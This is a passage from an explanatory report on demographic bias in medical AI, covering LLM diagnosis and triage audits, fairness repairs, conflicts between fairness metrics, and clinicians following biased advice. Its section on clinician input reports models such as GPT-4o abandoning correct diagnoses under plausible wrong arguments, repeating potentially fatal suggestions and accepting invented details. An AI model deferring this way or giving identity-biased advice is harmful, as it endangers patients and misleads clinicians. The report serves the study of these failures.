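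Members of the same team later tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using 32 identity labels and an unlabelled control. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 flagged patients with several of the LGBTQIA+ labels for mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had flagged comparable groups in 41–73% of cases.

### One diagnosis for an ambiguous patient

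Identity may have more influence when the medical facts leave room for doubt. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested this with 1,152 written cases and ten versions of LLMs from five developers. Half of the cases described unmistakable anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous, and there the diagnosis varied with race and ethnicity:

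| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |

Ten language models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of ambiguous cases involving Asian patients. They diagnosed depression in none of the 720 answers about white women and anorexia in only 7 of the 720 answers about Latine men.

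McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than white patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but their figure of 6.09 is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds, meaning the chance of getting the diagnosis divided by the chance of not getting it. Black patients received the diagnosis 2.5 times as often as white patients (62% versus 24.8%). That is still a large gap between patients whose symptoms were described in identical words, and all ten models showed a gap in the same direction.

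The answer format may have enlarged the effect, because the researchers told each model to reply with only the name of one diagnosis. For example, a model might put depression at 51% and anorexia at 49% for a Black patient, and the reverse for a white patient. It would then give the two patients different diagnoses if it had to name one, even though its answers would be nearly the same if it were asked for a list of possibilities. McCalla and colleagues accept that the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use, but they argue that the format is unlikely to explain the effect's direction, since every patient's case used the same format.

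It is also unclear which patients got the worse answer. One ambiguous case describes a patient who is withdrawn, has little appetite and denies any preoccupation with food or weight, so depression is a defensible diagnosis. The experiment shows that the patient's identity changed the answer, but it cannot be used to estimate how many patients with anorexia a model would miss.

### Stereotypes and decisions

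Developers train LLMs to refuse openly prejudiced requests. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested whether stereotypes remain after this training. They had ten models sort lists of words such as "reliable" and "resistant" into two groups, for example white patients and Black patients.

The score is the share of positive words the model assigns to the advantaged group, plus the share of negative words it assigns to the other group, minus 1. If a model assigns 8 of 10 positive words to white patients and 7 of 10 negative words to Black patients, it scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. An even split scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. The average score was 0.38 over all topics and 0.61 for race. GPT-4o scored 0.997 when the words were about whether patients follow their treatment.

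In another task, the models wrote short profiles of two patients, one white and one Black, and then chose which was more likely to follow treatment. Across all the topics, about 66% of decisions matched the stereotype, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Unlike in a counterfactual audit, the models invented the profiles, so the patients could differ in more than race. The task also made the models choose between two people, which a doctor asking about one patient does not do. In a smaller check by Jia and colleagues on real case reports, changing only the demographic labels shifted GPT-4o's recommendations.

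The abstract states that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in the results were below 1, so stronger associations went with fewer such choices. Jia and colleagues suggest that blatant stereotypes trigger the models' safety training, though they did not test this explanation. For income and social class, the models' associations were strong (0.56), yet their decisions were less biased than on any other topic. A high score on a word association test is therefore weak evidence that a model will give a patient worse advice.

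### Have the differences shrunk?

The most encouraging evidence is on pain treatment. An early audit found that GPT-2's and GPT-3's answers about pain treatment varied with the patient's race and sex, but a later audit of GPT-4 and Gemini found no such effect. Young and Matthews then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man with the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, whether the case stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name.

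Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model made a much bigger difference. One configuration gave the same white man the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, also showed no significant effect of race or sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined 960 answers about how urgently a patient needed care. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data were compatible with anything from an 8-percentage-point gap in Black patients' favour to a 14-point gap against them, so a serious bias could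 have gone undetected. In one diabetic emergency, the advice was not urgent enough in four of eight answers about Black patients and one of eight about white patients.

The same test found that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of clear emergencies, a systematic error that affected patients in general. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test made the system choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. They tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for triage errors in general, not for differences between groups.

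Other audits still find differences, and not always for the characteristics that researchers check most often. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. A hospital that tested that model only for race and sex would have missed these harmful changes.

Racial and sex differences look smaller in some recent tests, but the tests use different cases and questions, so they don't establish a clear general decline. The GPT-5 study, the closest to a like-for-like comparison, found no improvement. Audits also lag behind model releases. The commercial models in the November 2026 pain audit included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

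### When the user supplies the bias

A model with no bias of its own can still give biased advice if its user types in a biased opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how far a clinician's view changes a model's answer. They tested 21 versions of eight models, with various reasoning settings, on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They gave each version a case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, and separately with a list from a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. They told the models to do their own analysis.

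The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none.

The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and the equivalent version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

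Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the models. A correct argument changed GPT-4o's wrong answers every time, but a plausible wrong argument also changed its correct answers 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 resisted both kinds of argument, giving up a correct diagnosis in only 6–7% of cases and accepting a valid correction in only 26–28%.

These experiments measured the effect of wrong advice in general and did not vary the patients' identity, so applying them to algorithmic bias is an inference, though a fairly direct one. For example, a doctor might assume that a woman's chest pain is anxiety and mention this when asking a model for help. If the model then lists anxiety first, the doctor may take that as an independent second opinion when it partly repeats the doctor's own assumption. For models that are easily swayed by the clinician's opinion,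 Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before telling it what the clinician thinks.

When the clinician's message included an admission of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. However, it did not become reliably less likely to repeat the most dangerous suggestions. Another method is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, this meant that they repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, but kept only 73.1% of an expert's helpful suggestions.

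Patients and their families can also influence a model's answers. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when the message mentioned that friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. When Omar and colleagues inserted one invented medical detail into standard cases, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. Adding one instruction reduced this to 7.67%.

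### Using AI to correct or detect bias

A simple way to reduce a model's bias is to tell it to be fair. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary for clinicians by UCSF CODEX, reports that such prompts reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases in the Nature Medicine audit. They did not help in the other third, and the bias may still be large in cases where they reduced it.

Jia and colleagues tried a similar prompt on the word association test. GPT-4o's average bias score fell by 0.262 and DeepSeek-V3's fell by 0.237, but the DeepSeek-V3 change was not statistically significant because the effect varied so much between topics. DeepSeek-V3's score for patient race dropped from 0.945 to 0.048, so the prompt almost eliminated that stereotype while leaving others in place.

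The experiment also tested a reviewer agent, a second AI that checks and corrects the first one's answers. When GPT-4o reviewed DeepSeek-V3's word lists, the average score fell by 0.474, and bias decreased in 75% of the categories. Both remedies changed how models sorted words, but the experiment did not test whether they would also change the advice a patient receives. It would be unsafe to assume they would, because the models' associations predicted their decisions poorly.

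Finding bias in ordinary medical answers is harder, and a Rwandan evaluation suggests that LLMs are bad at it. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 questions asked by community health workers. Five LLMs and a Rwandan clinician answered each question, giving about 3,000 answers. Six other local clinicians and five LLM judges then scored the answers on the same 11 criteria, including potential for demographic bias.

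The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, and a weighted panel of judges matched them on five. No judge or panel matched them on demographic bias. The LLMs gave almost every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians saw potential bias in some answers. The judges had the full scoring guide and four examples of human scores, but Williams and colleagues did not try to improve the prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap. The clinicians' scores do not prove bias, since they reflect an agreed opinion about each answer and no one tested whether the answers changed when the patient's identity did.

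An evaluation by Claude cost about 12 cents and one by a clinician cost $9.17, so a hospital could afford to have an LLM judge check every answer its system gives. But the Rwandan evidence suggests that the LLM would give almost perfect scores for fairness even when the hospital's own clinicians could see a problem.

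## How far AI can make medical decisions less biased

Developers can try to correct a biased model by changing what it learns to predict, which patients it learns from, how much each mistake counts in training, or the score at which it flags a patient. These changes often reduce bias on the data the developers used, but sometimes they don't work on other data. In a few cases, AI has also made care fairer than it was without AI, or shown how it could, by detecting illness that the usual measures missed or by bringing a test to people who were not getting one.

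### Four ways to repair a model

A better training target helps when the bias comes from a proxy label. Retraining the cost-based risk score to predict chronic conditions, for example, nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its top-ranked group. But somebody has to find or collect the better label, and it may have its own faults. A count of chronic conditions leaves out every illness that a doctor failed to diagnose.

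If the label is sound but one group is rare in the data, developers can change how much that group counts in training. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this in a model that outlines the parts of the heart on MRI scans. Doctors use such outlines to take measurements that affect treatment. The team deliberately trained the model on scans of 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people to create a large bias to correct.

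Oversampling repeats the same 15 Black people's scans so that half the images in each training batch come from Black people and half from White people. Reweighting leaves the batches unchanged but multiplies the penalty for errors on the smaller group. Here an error on one Black person's scan counted about 281 times as much as an error on one White person's (4,221 ÷ 15). The third method calculates the average error in each group and adjusts the model to reduce the largest.

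The scores below measure how well the model's outlines overlapped with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. The model was tested on scans from people whose scans were not used to train it.

| Method | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Training for the worst-served group | 0.893 | 0.865 |

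Oversampling almost closed the gap and barely worsened the results for White people. Reweighting made the results worse for both groups, even though in theory it does much the same thing as oversampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that giving a few people so much weight made the model learn less from everyone else. A developer could not have known which method would work without trying them.

Collecting new data is slower and more expensive than repeating the same 15 scans, but it gives the model new information. Lee and colleagues cite one skin-disease model in which further training on more diverse images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. The size of an improvement can depend on the measure, though. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a change to a chest X-ray model's training data that reduced the bias in false-positive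 rates between White patients and Black patients on Medicaid by 69%, but reduced the bias in false-negative rates by only 33%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the easiest fix because it doesn't require changing the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simulated example with two groups, in which a score of 40%, for instance, means a 40% chance of the outcome in either group. If the tool flags everyone who scores 50% or more, it misses 28.2% of the true cases in group A and 52.6% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 30% reduces the share of its true cases missed to 26.6%.

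In exchange, group B's false-positive rate rises from 9.3% to 26.9%. The share of group B's flags that are correct falls from 68.5% to about 54%, calculated from the same figures. The tool also now treats two patients with the same 40% risk differently, flagging the one in group B and clearing the one in group A. Some people would call that a new unfairness, and the tool can do it only if it is given each patient's group. Repairs of this type adjust a finished model's output, and *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* reports that researchers have not extensively tested most of them on clinical data.

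### Making results equal by making them worse

A fairness method can narrow the gap between two groups by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many methods rely partly on the second approach, which they call levelling down.

They use the example of a tool that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 future cancers in white patients and 60 of every 100 in Black patients. The developers lower the cutoff for Black patients until it catches 70, and decide that going further would send too many healthy people for scans. The developers could remove the last 10 points of the gap by raising the cutoff for white patients until the tool catches only 70 of their cancers too. It would then miss 10 more of every 100 cancers in white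 patients, and no Black patient would be better off.

Software can automatically lower detection in the better-served group to help close the gap between groups, though no sensible doctor would ask for this. A typical method has to make detection equal while keeping overall accuracy as high as it can. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, since many of them are wrong anyway, and both groups have some. So the method changes uncertain cases to "high risk" in the worse-served group and to "low risk" in the better-served one. Closing the gap only by raising detection in the worse-served group would mean changing more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

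Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used fairness toolkits on standard non-medical examples and found levelling down in both. They also cite research on image models in which most fairness methods lowered average detection in every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap between groups, which is zero whether the tool catches 80% of cancers in both groups or 70% in both.

The objection applies only to losses that help nobody. If a nursing programme has 100 places, giving one to a sicker Black patient means taking it from a healthier white patient, but that loss helps the sicker patient. For other cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate, such as catching at least 75% of cancers in every group. A tool that already catches 80% in one group then doesn't need to be made worse for that group. The hospital still has to choose the minimum and pay for the extra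 false alarms.

A pneumonia study from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has helped. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays, then applied two repairs at once, balancing the sexes in the training batches and penalising the model for holding information that reveals a patient's sex. The test set had 250 women and 250 men with pneumonia, and 250 of each without it.

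| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 73 | 69 |
| Healthy men wrongly flagged | 55 | 63 |
| Women's pneumonia detected | 200 | 201 |
| Men's pneumonia detected | 205 | 215 |

The difference in false alarms between men and women shrank from 18 people to 6, but two-thirds of that reduction came from extra false alarms among men. The difference in detection grew from 5 people to 14, because the repaired model found ten more cases in men and only one more in women. It could be considered fairer if avoiding unnecessary antibiotics matters most, but less fair if catching pneumonia does. With so few patients, some of these changes may be due to chance.

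### Why fairness measures conflict

Better engineering might have improved the pneumonia model on both measures. But some fairness measures conflict however good the engineers are, as long as the model makes mistakes and the condition is more common in one group than in the other. The reason is a formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to study predictions of reoffending:

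false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the prevalence, the share of the group that has the condition. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and FNR is the false-negative rate. The formula holds for any yes-or-no test because it follows from counting the same patients in different ways.

In a hypothetical example, a condition affects 30% of the 1,000 people in group A and 10% of the 1,000 people in group B. An AI tool that checks for the condition seems fair because, in both groups, it misses 20% of ill patients and 60% of the people it flags are ill.

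| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged (80%) | 240 | 80 |
| All flagged patients (60% of them ill) | 400 | 133 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 160 | 53 |
| All healthy patients | 700 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 22.9% | 5.9% |

A healthy person in group A is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm. Nobody designed the tool to do this; it happens because group A has more ill patients to find. At the same PPV, group A therefore also has more false alarms, spread among fewer healthy people.

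A hospital that wants equal false-positive rates has to give up either equal false-negative rates or equal PPV. It could keep the 20% false-negative rate in both groups and accept a false-positive rate of 22.9% in both. Then only 28% of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 60% in group A, and doctors might reasonably start to take group B's flags less seriously. Or it could keep the PPV at 60% in both groups and lower group A's false-positive rate to 5.9%, but the tool would then miss 79% of the ill patients in group A.

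The conflict disappears if the condition is equally common in both groups or if the tool never makes a mistake. Otherwise the hospital must decide which inequality does the least harm, and that depends on what happens to patients after the tool flags them. If the next step is a cheap blood test and a missed case can be fatal, equal false-negative rates seem the most important, but if the next step is risky surgery, false alarms matter much more. A statistician can work out the options, but choosing one requires a judgement about patients' interests, and the hospital should be able to say who made that judgement and why.

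Even an equal false-positive rate may mean less than it appears to. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), using the example of judges detaining defendants before trial, points out that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If the hospital screened another 700 plainly healthy people from group A and the tool cleared them all, the false-positive rate would halve to 11.4%, but the same 160 people would still get false alarms.

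Missed diagnoses can distort these rates too, because some of the flags that the hospital counts as false alarms may be correct.

### Repairs that fail at a new hospital

Hospitals often buy models that developers trained on other hospitals' patients, so a method for reducing bias has to work beyond the hospital where the model was trained. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital, using several methods for reducing bias, then tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The study measured algorithmic bias in the models' answers and involved no clinicians.

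The repairs worked well on the Boston images. A standard model for detecting an enlarged heart had false-negative rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 and over. Two of the methods closed that gap while keeping overall accuracy about the same. One trained the model to improve its results for the worst-served group, and the other removed information about the patient's group from the model's internal representation of the image.

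As the conflict between fairness measures would suggest, among models that sorted healthy from abnormal X-rays, those with more equal error rates across groups tended to have less equal calibration, or how closely a predicted risk matches the real one. Doctors who read the score as a probability could therefore be more misled about one group than another.

The fairness gains did not reliably carry over to the other hospitals. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, such as fluid around the lungs and age. In five of them, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston did little to predict fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much better, so a hospital that confirms a new model's accuracy could wrongly assume that the model is also as fair as promised.

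One model trained in California shows how this can happen. On images from California, it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On images from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair at new hospitals. On average, models whose internal representations revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race had smaller fairness gaps there than models chosen for having the smallest gap where they were developed. This method is useful to developers who cannot get outside data, but it would be a mistake for diseases in which sex or age has a real medical role. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, one of the study's lead authors said hospitals should test any outside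 model on their own patients, and train their own model if they have enough data.

In the heart-scan study, Lee and colleagues later tested oversampling, their most successful repair, on scans of 84 patients from a London hospital. The unrepaired model had only a small gap there, 0.007, and oversampling increased it to 0.012. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the result does not show that oversampling did harm, but a method that nearly eliminated a large bias in one dataset did nothing useful in another.

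A fix aimed at the cause of the bias worked better. Earlier work by the same team had traced much of the bias to parts of the image outside the heart, so they cropped those parts out. One model found the heart, and a second outlined it on the cropped image. Combined with oversampling, this raised the London scores from 0.886 to 0.928 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.920 for Black patients. The gap hardly changed, but the method avoided levelling down because results became more accurate for both groups.

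These are still tests on stored images. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a September 2026 review, treats success at outside hospitals as stronger evidence than success in-house, but warns that a model's behavior can change again once clinicians use it.

### Knee pain that X-ray grades missed

AI can also reveal bias in measures doctors already use. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues because they built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

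Black patients in the US report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays show the same grade of arthritis. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, may not capture all the damage that causes pain. The cause matters for treatment because surgery can help with damage inside the knee but not with stress.

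Pierson's team trained a model to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than to reproduce radiologists' grades. They trained it on about 25,000 images and tested it on 1,295 different patients. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The standard grades accounted for 9% of that difference, and the model's scores accounted for 43%. Much of the pain that the grades could not explain therefore had visible signs in the knee.

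The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A model trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grades did, while models trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much.

This could affect who gets a knee replacement, since patients with worse X-ray grades are more likely to have one. The researchers simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe damage for surgery. When they replaced the standard grade with the model's score, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

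No surgeon used the score, however, and nobody yet knows whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from an operation. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the model relied on. The score was also a weak predictor of an individual's pain, explaining 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the standard grades. The study is good evidence that the old measure was worse for Black patients, but it does not show whether a clinic would make fairer decisions with the new one.

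### Eye exams without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so US guidelines recommend an eye exam every year. Many patients never get one, partly because it requires an appointment at another clinic. An autonomous AI system can examine photographs of the retina during a primary care visit and give a result without an eye doctor reading them.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compares the share of diabetic patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine who had a yearly eye exam in 2019 and in 2021, before and after some of its clinics got autonomous AI for these exams in 2020. The study covered more than 17,000 patients in each year. The share rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at clinics that got the AI and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences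 between the patients, the AI clinics improved by 7.6 percentage points more than the others.

The exam rate for Black patients rose by 12.2 percentage points at the AI clinics, more than the average gain, and fell by 0.6 points at the others. Patients on Medicaid gained 13.7 points. At the AI clinics, 61.1% of Asian patients and 45.5% of Black patients had the exam before the AI was introduced. Two years later, the gap had narrowed to 3.5 points.

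Some groups hardly gained. The rate rose by 0.4 points for Asian patients, who already had a high rate. It rose by 2.8 points for patients who did not speak English, even though they started from a lower level. This second estimate is very uncertain because the AI clinics had only 130 such patients in 2021, but a machine may not help patients who cannot understand what the staff are offering.

The health system did not choose the AI clinics at random, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years, so something else may explain part of the gain. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial, makes that less of a worry. It reports that the AI exam led more young people with diabetes to complete their screening, in a racially and ethnically diverse group. Those with eye disease were also more likely to see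 a specialist, and the exam would do them little good if they didn't.

In both cases, care became more equal because more people had the test, so neither result shows that the software judges retinas more fairly than doctors do. A system with the same accuracy for everyone could achieve the same effect. The benefit also depends on which clinics buy the software. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt the technology. If that continues, the software could widen gaps between clinics even if it narrows them within the clinics that use it.

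### A corrected kidney formula

Some of the best evidence that a fairer calculation can change patients' treatment involves no AI. In the US, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, and waiting time is a major factor in who gets a kidney. The race term in the older kidney equation kept some Black patients' estimates above 20, so they started building up waiting time late.

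The national transplant network banned race-based equations in July 2022. The ban helped new patients but did not help people already on the waiting list with the wrong start date. From January 2023, the network required every transplant programme to identify Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and apply to have their lost waiting time restored.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change, then levelled off. A commentator quoted by ConsultantLive said that the increase did not reduce transplants for patients of other races, and that getting onto the list remains the harder problem.

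Many people who qualified for the correction never received it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) followed 274 eligible patients at a large transplant centre in Illinois, of whom only 109 regained any waiting time. Another 104 had no suitable blood test on record from before they started dialysis, nine had died, and most of the rest had already left the list or received a transplant. Members of minority groups are more likely to discover their kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis, so patients with the least earlier care may also be the least able to prove that they lost time because of the formula.

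Developers can replace a biased AI model in a day, but the decisions it has already influenced stay in place until someone goes back through the records.

### Doctors, GPT-4 and one patient with chest pain

All of these examples changed a measurement, a formula or access to a test. AI might also reduce bias by improving doctors' decisions about patients they would otherwise treat unequally. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 50 US physicians.

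Each physician watched a video of an actor describing an episode of tiredness and breathlessness after a walk. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians did not know that the study was about patients' race or sex. They also saw a heart tracing, then answered four multiple-choice questions about how urgent the case was, how high the risk was and which treatments to give.

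After each answer, they could consult GPT-4 and change their answer. For the first two questions, they all read the same response, which the researchers had prepared in advance. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

| | White male patient | Black female patient |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 25 | 25 |
| Correct before GPT-4 | 47% | 63% |
| Correct after GPT-4 | 65% | 80% |
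| Average gain, out of four questions | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Much of the improvement came from the first question, on which the physicians initially did poorly. Only 12% chose to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, and 26% would have sent the patient home with a low dose and an appointment in a week.

Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias, which fairly describes the averages in this one case. Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024) reported the result similarly. However, the trial cannot show that AI removes bias.

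The main reason is that the Black patient had no disadvantage to remove. Physicians who saw her scored 16 percentage points higher at the start than those who saw the white man, and 15 points higher at the end. If the starting scores had been reversed, with 63% for the white man and 47% for the Black woman, the same gains would have taken them to about 81% and 65%. Both patients would have received better care, but the bias would have been as large as before.

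An earlier study with the same videos found a bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues are not sure why theirs did not. A researcher watched the physicians over a video call, which may have made them more careful, or perhaps this kind of bias appears in some studies and not in others.

A single case also leaves out most of the patients one would worry about. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (Harris, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites research on emergency patients with acute heart problems in which the odds of a mistaken discharge were 6.7 times as high for women under 55 and 2.2 times as high for nonwhite patients. The patient in the video is a retiree over 65. Because the two actors differed in both race and sex, a bias against women and a bias in favour of Black patients, or the reverse, could have cancelled out unnoticed.

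The nearly identical gains are weaker evidence of equal benefit than they look. The difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.88), but with 25 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

GPT-4 had an advantage too, because the written case summary it was given described a subtle abnormality that physicians had to spot on the tracing themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. They also found that by May 2024 a newer version of ChatGPT sometimes gave a less urgent answer to the first question.

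Most importantly, the advice was mostly good, and the prepared answers were the same whichever patient the physician had seen. The trial therefore tested whether physicians accept helpful advice equally for two patients, but not what they do when the advice is worse for one of them.

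## What clinicians do when AI advice is biased

Unlike the chest-pain trial, some experiments have deliberately given people wrong advice. In two of them, the advice was wrong for particular groups of patients, and clinicians who saw it made less accurate or less equal decisions.

### Clinicians follow biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep up with the body's needs, along with each patient's symptoms, blood results and chest X-ray. They then estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each a cause. A patient could have more than one.

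The first two cases came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. The next six came with an AI model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The trial's registry entry, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician saw one:

- The first model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
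- The second always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The third always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray.

The age and weight models therefore had an algorithmic bias, while the filter model only made a systematic error.

| AI help | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
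| Standard model with an image explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with an image explanation | 63.9% |

Without explanations, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times as much as the standard model raised it. According to The Hospitalist, most of that loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. In a hospital, a doctor might give antibiotics to an 85-year-old who has heart failure but not pneumonia, and take longer to treat the heart failure. All three biases made the models more likely to find a disease, so the experiment did not test the opposite error, in which a model classifies ill patients as healthy, as the chest X-ray models did with women and Black patients.

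The results pool all three biases and measure how much accuracy clinicians lost by using a biased model, but not how much worse older or heavier patients fared than others. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Participants answered an online survey, and an editorial published with the study warned that time pressure in ordinary work would probably make errors from biased AI worse.

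In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) directly measured how decisions differed by race and religion. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

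Clinicians who had no AI advice were no more likely to call the police for African American or Muslim men than for others. Another 90 clinicians got recommendations from a language model trained to suggest the police more often for these men. Their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not stated (1.01 to 2.21). With the first odds ratio, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of African American men in the same situation.

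The non-experts responded similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical training gave no visible protection. Clinicians who got recommendations from an unbiased model showed no significant gap, which suggests that the biased advice caused the unequal decisions.

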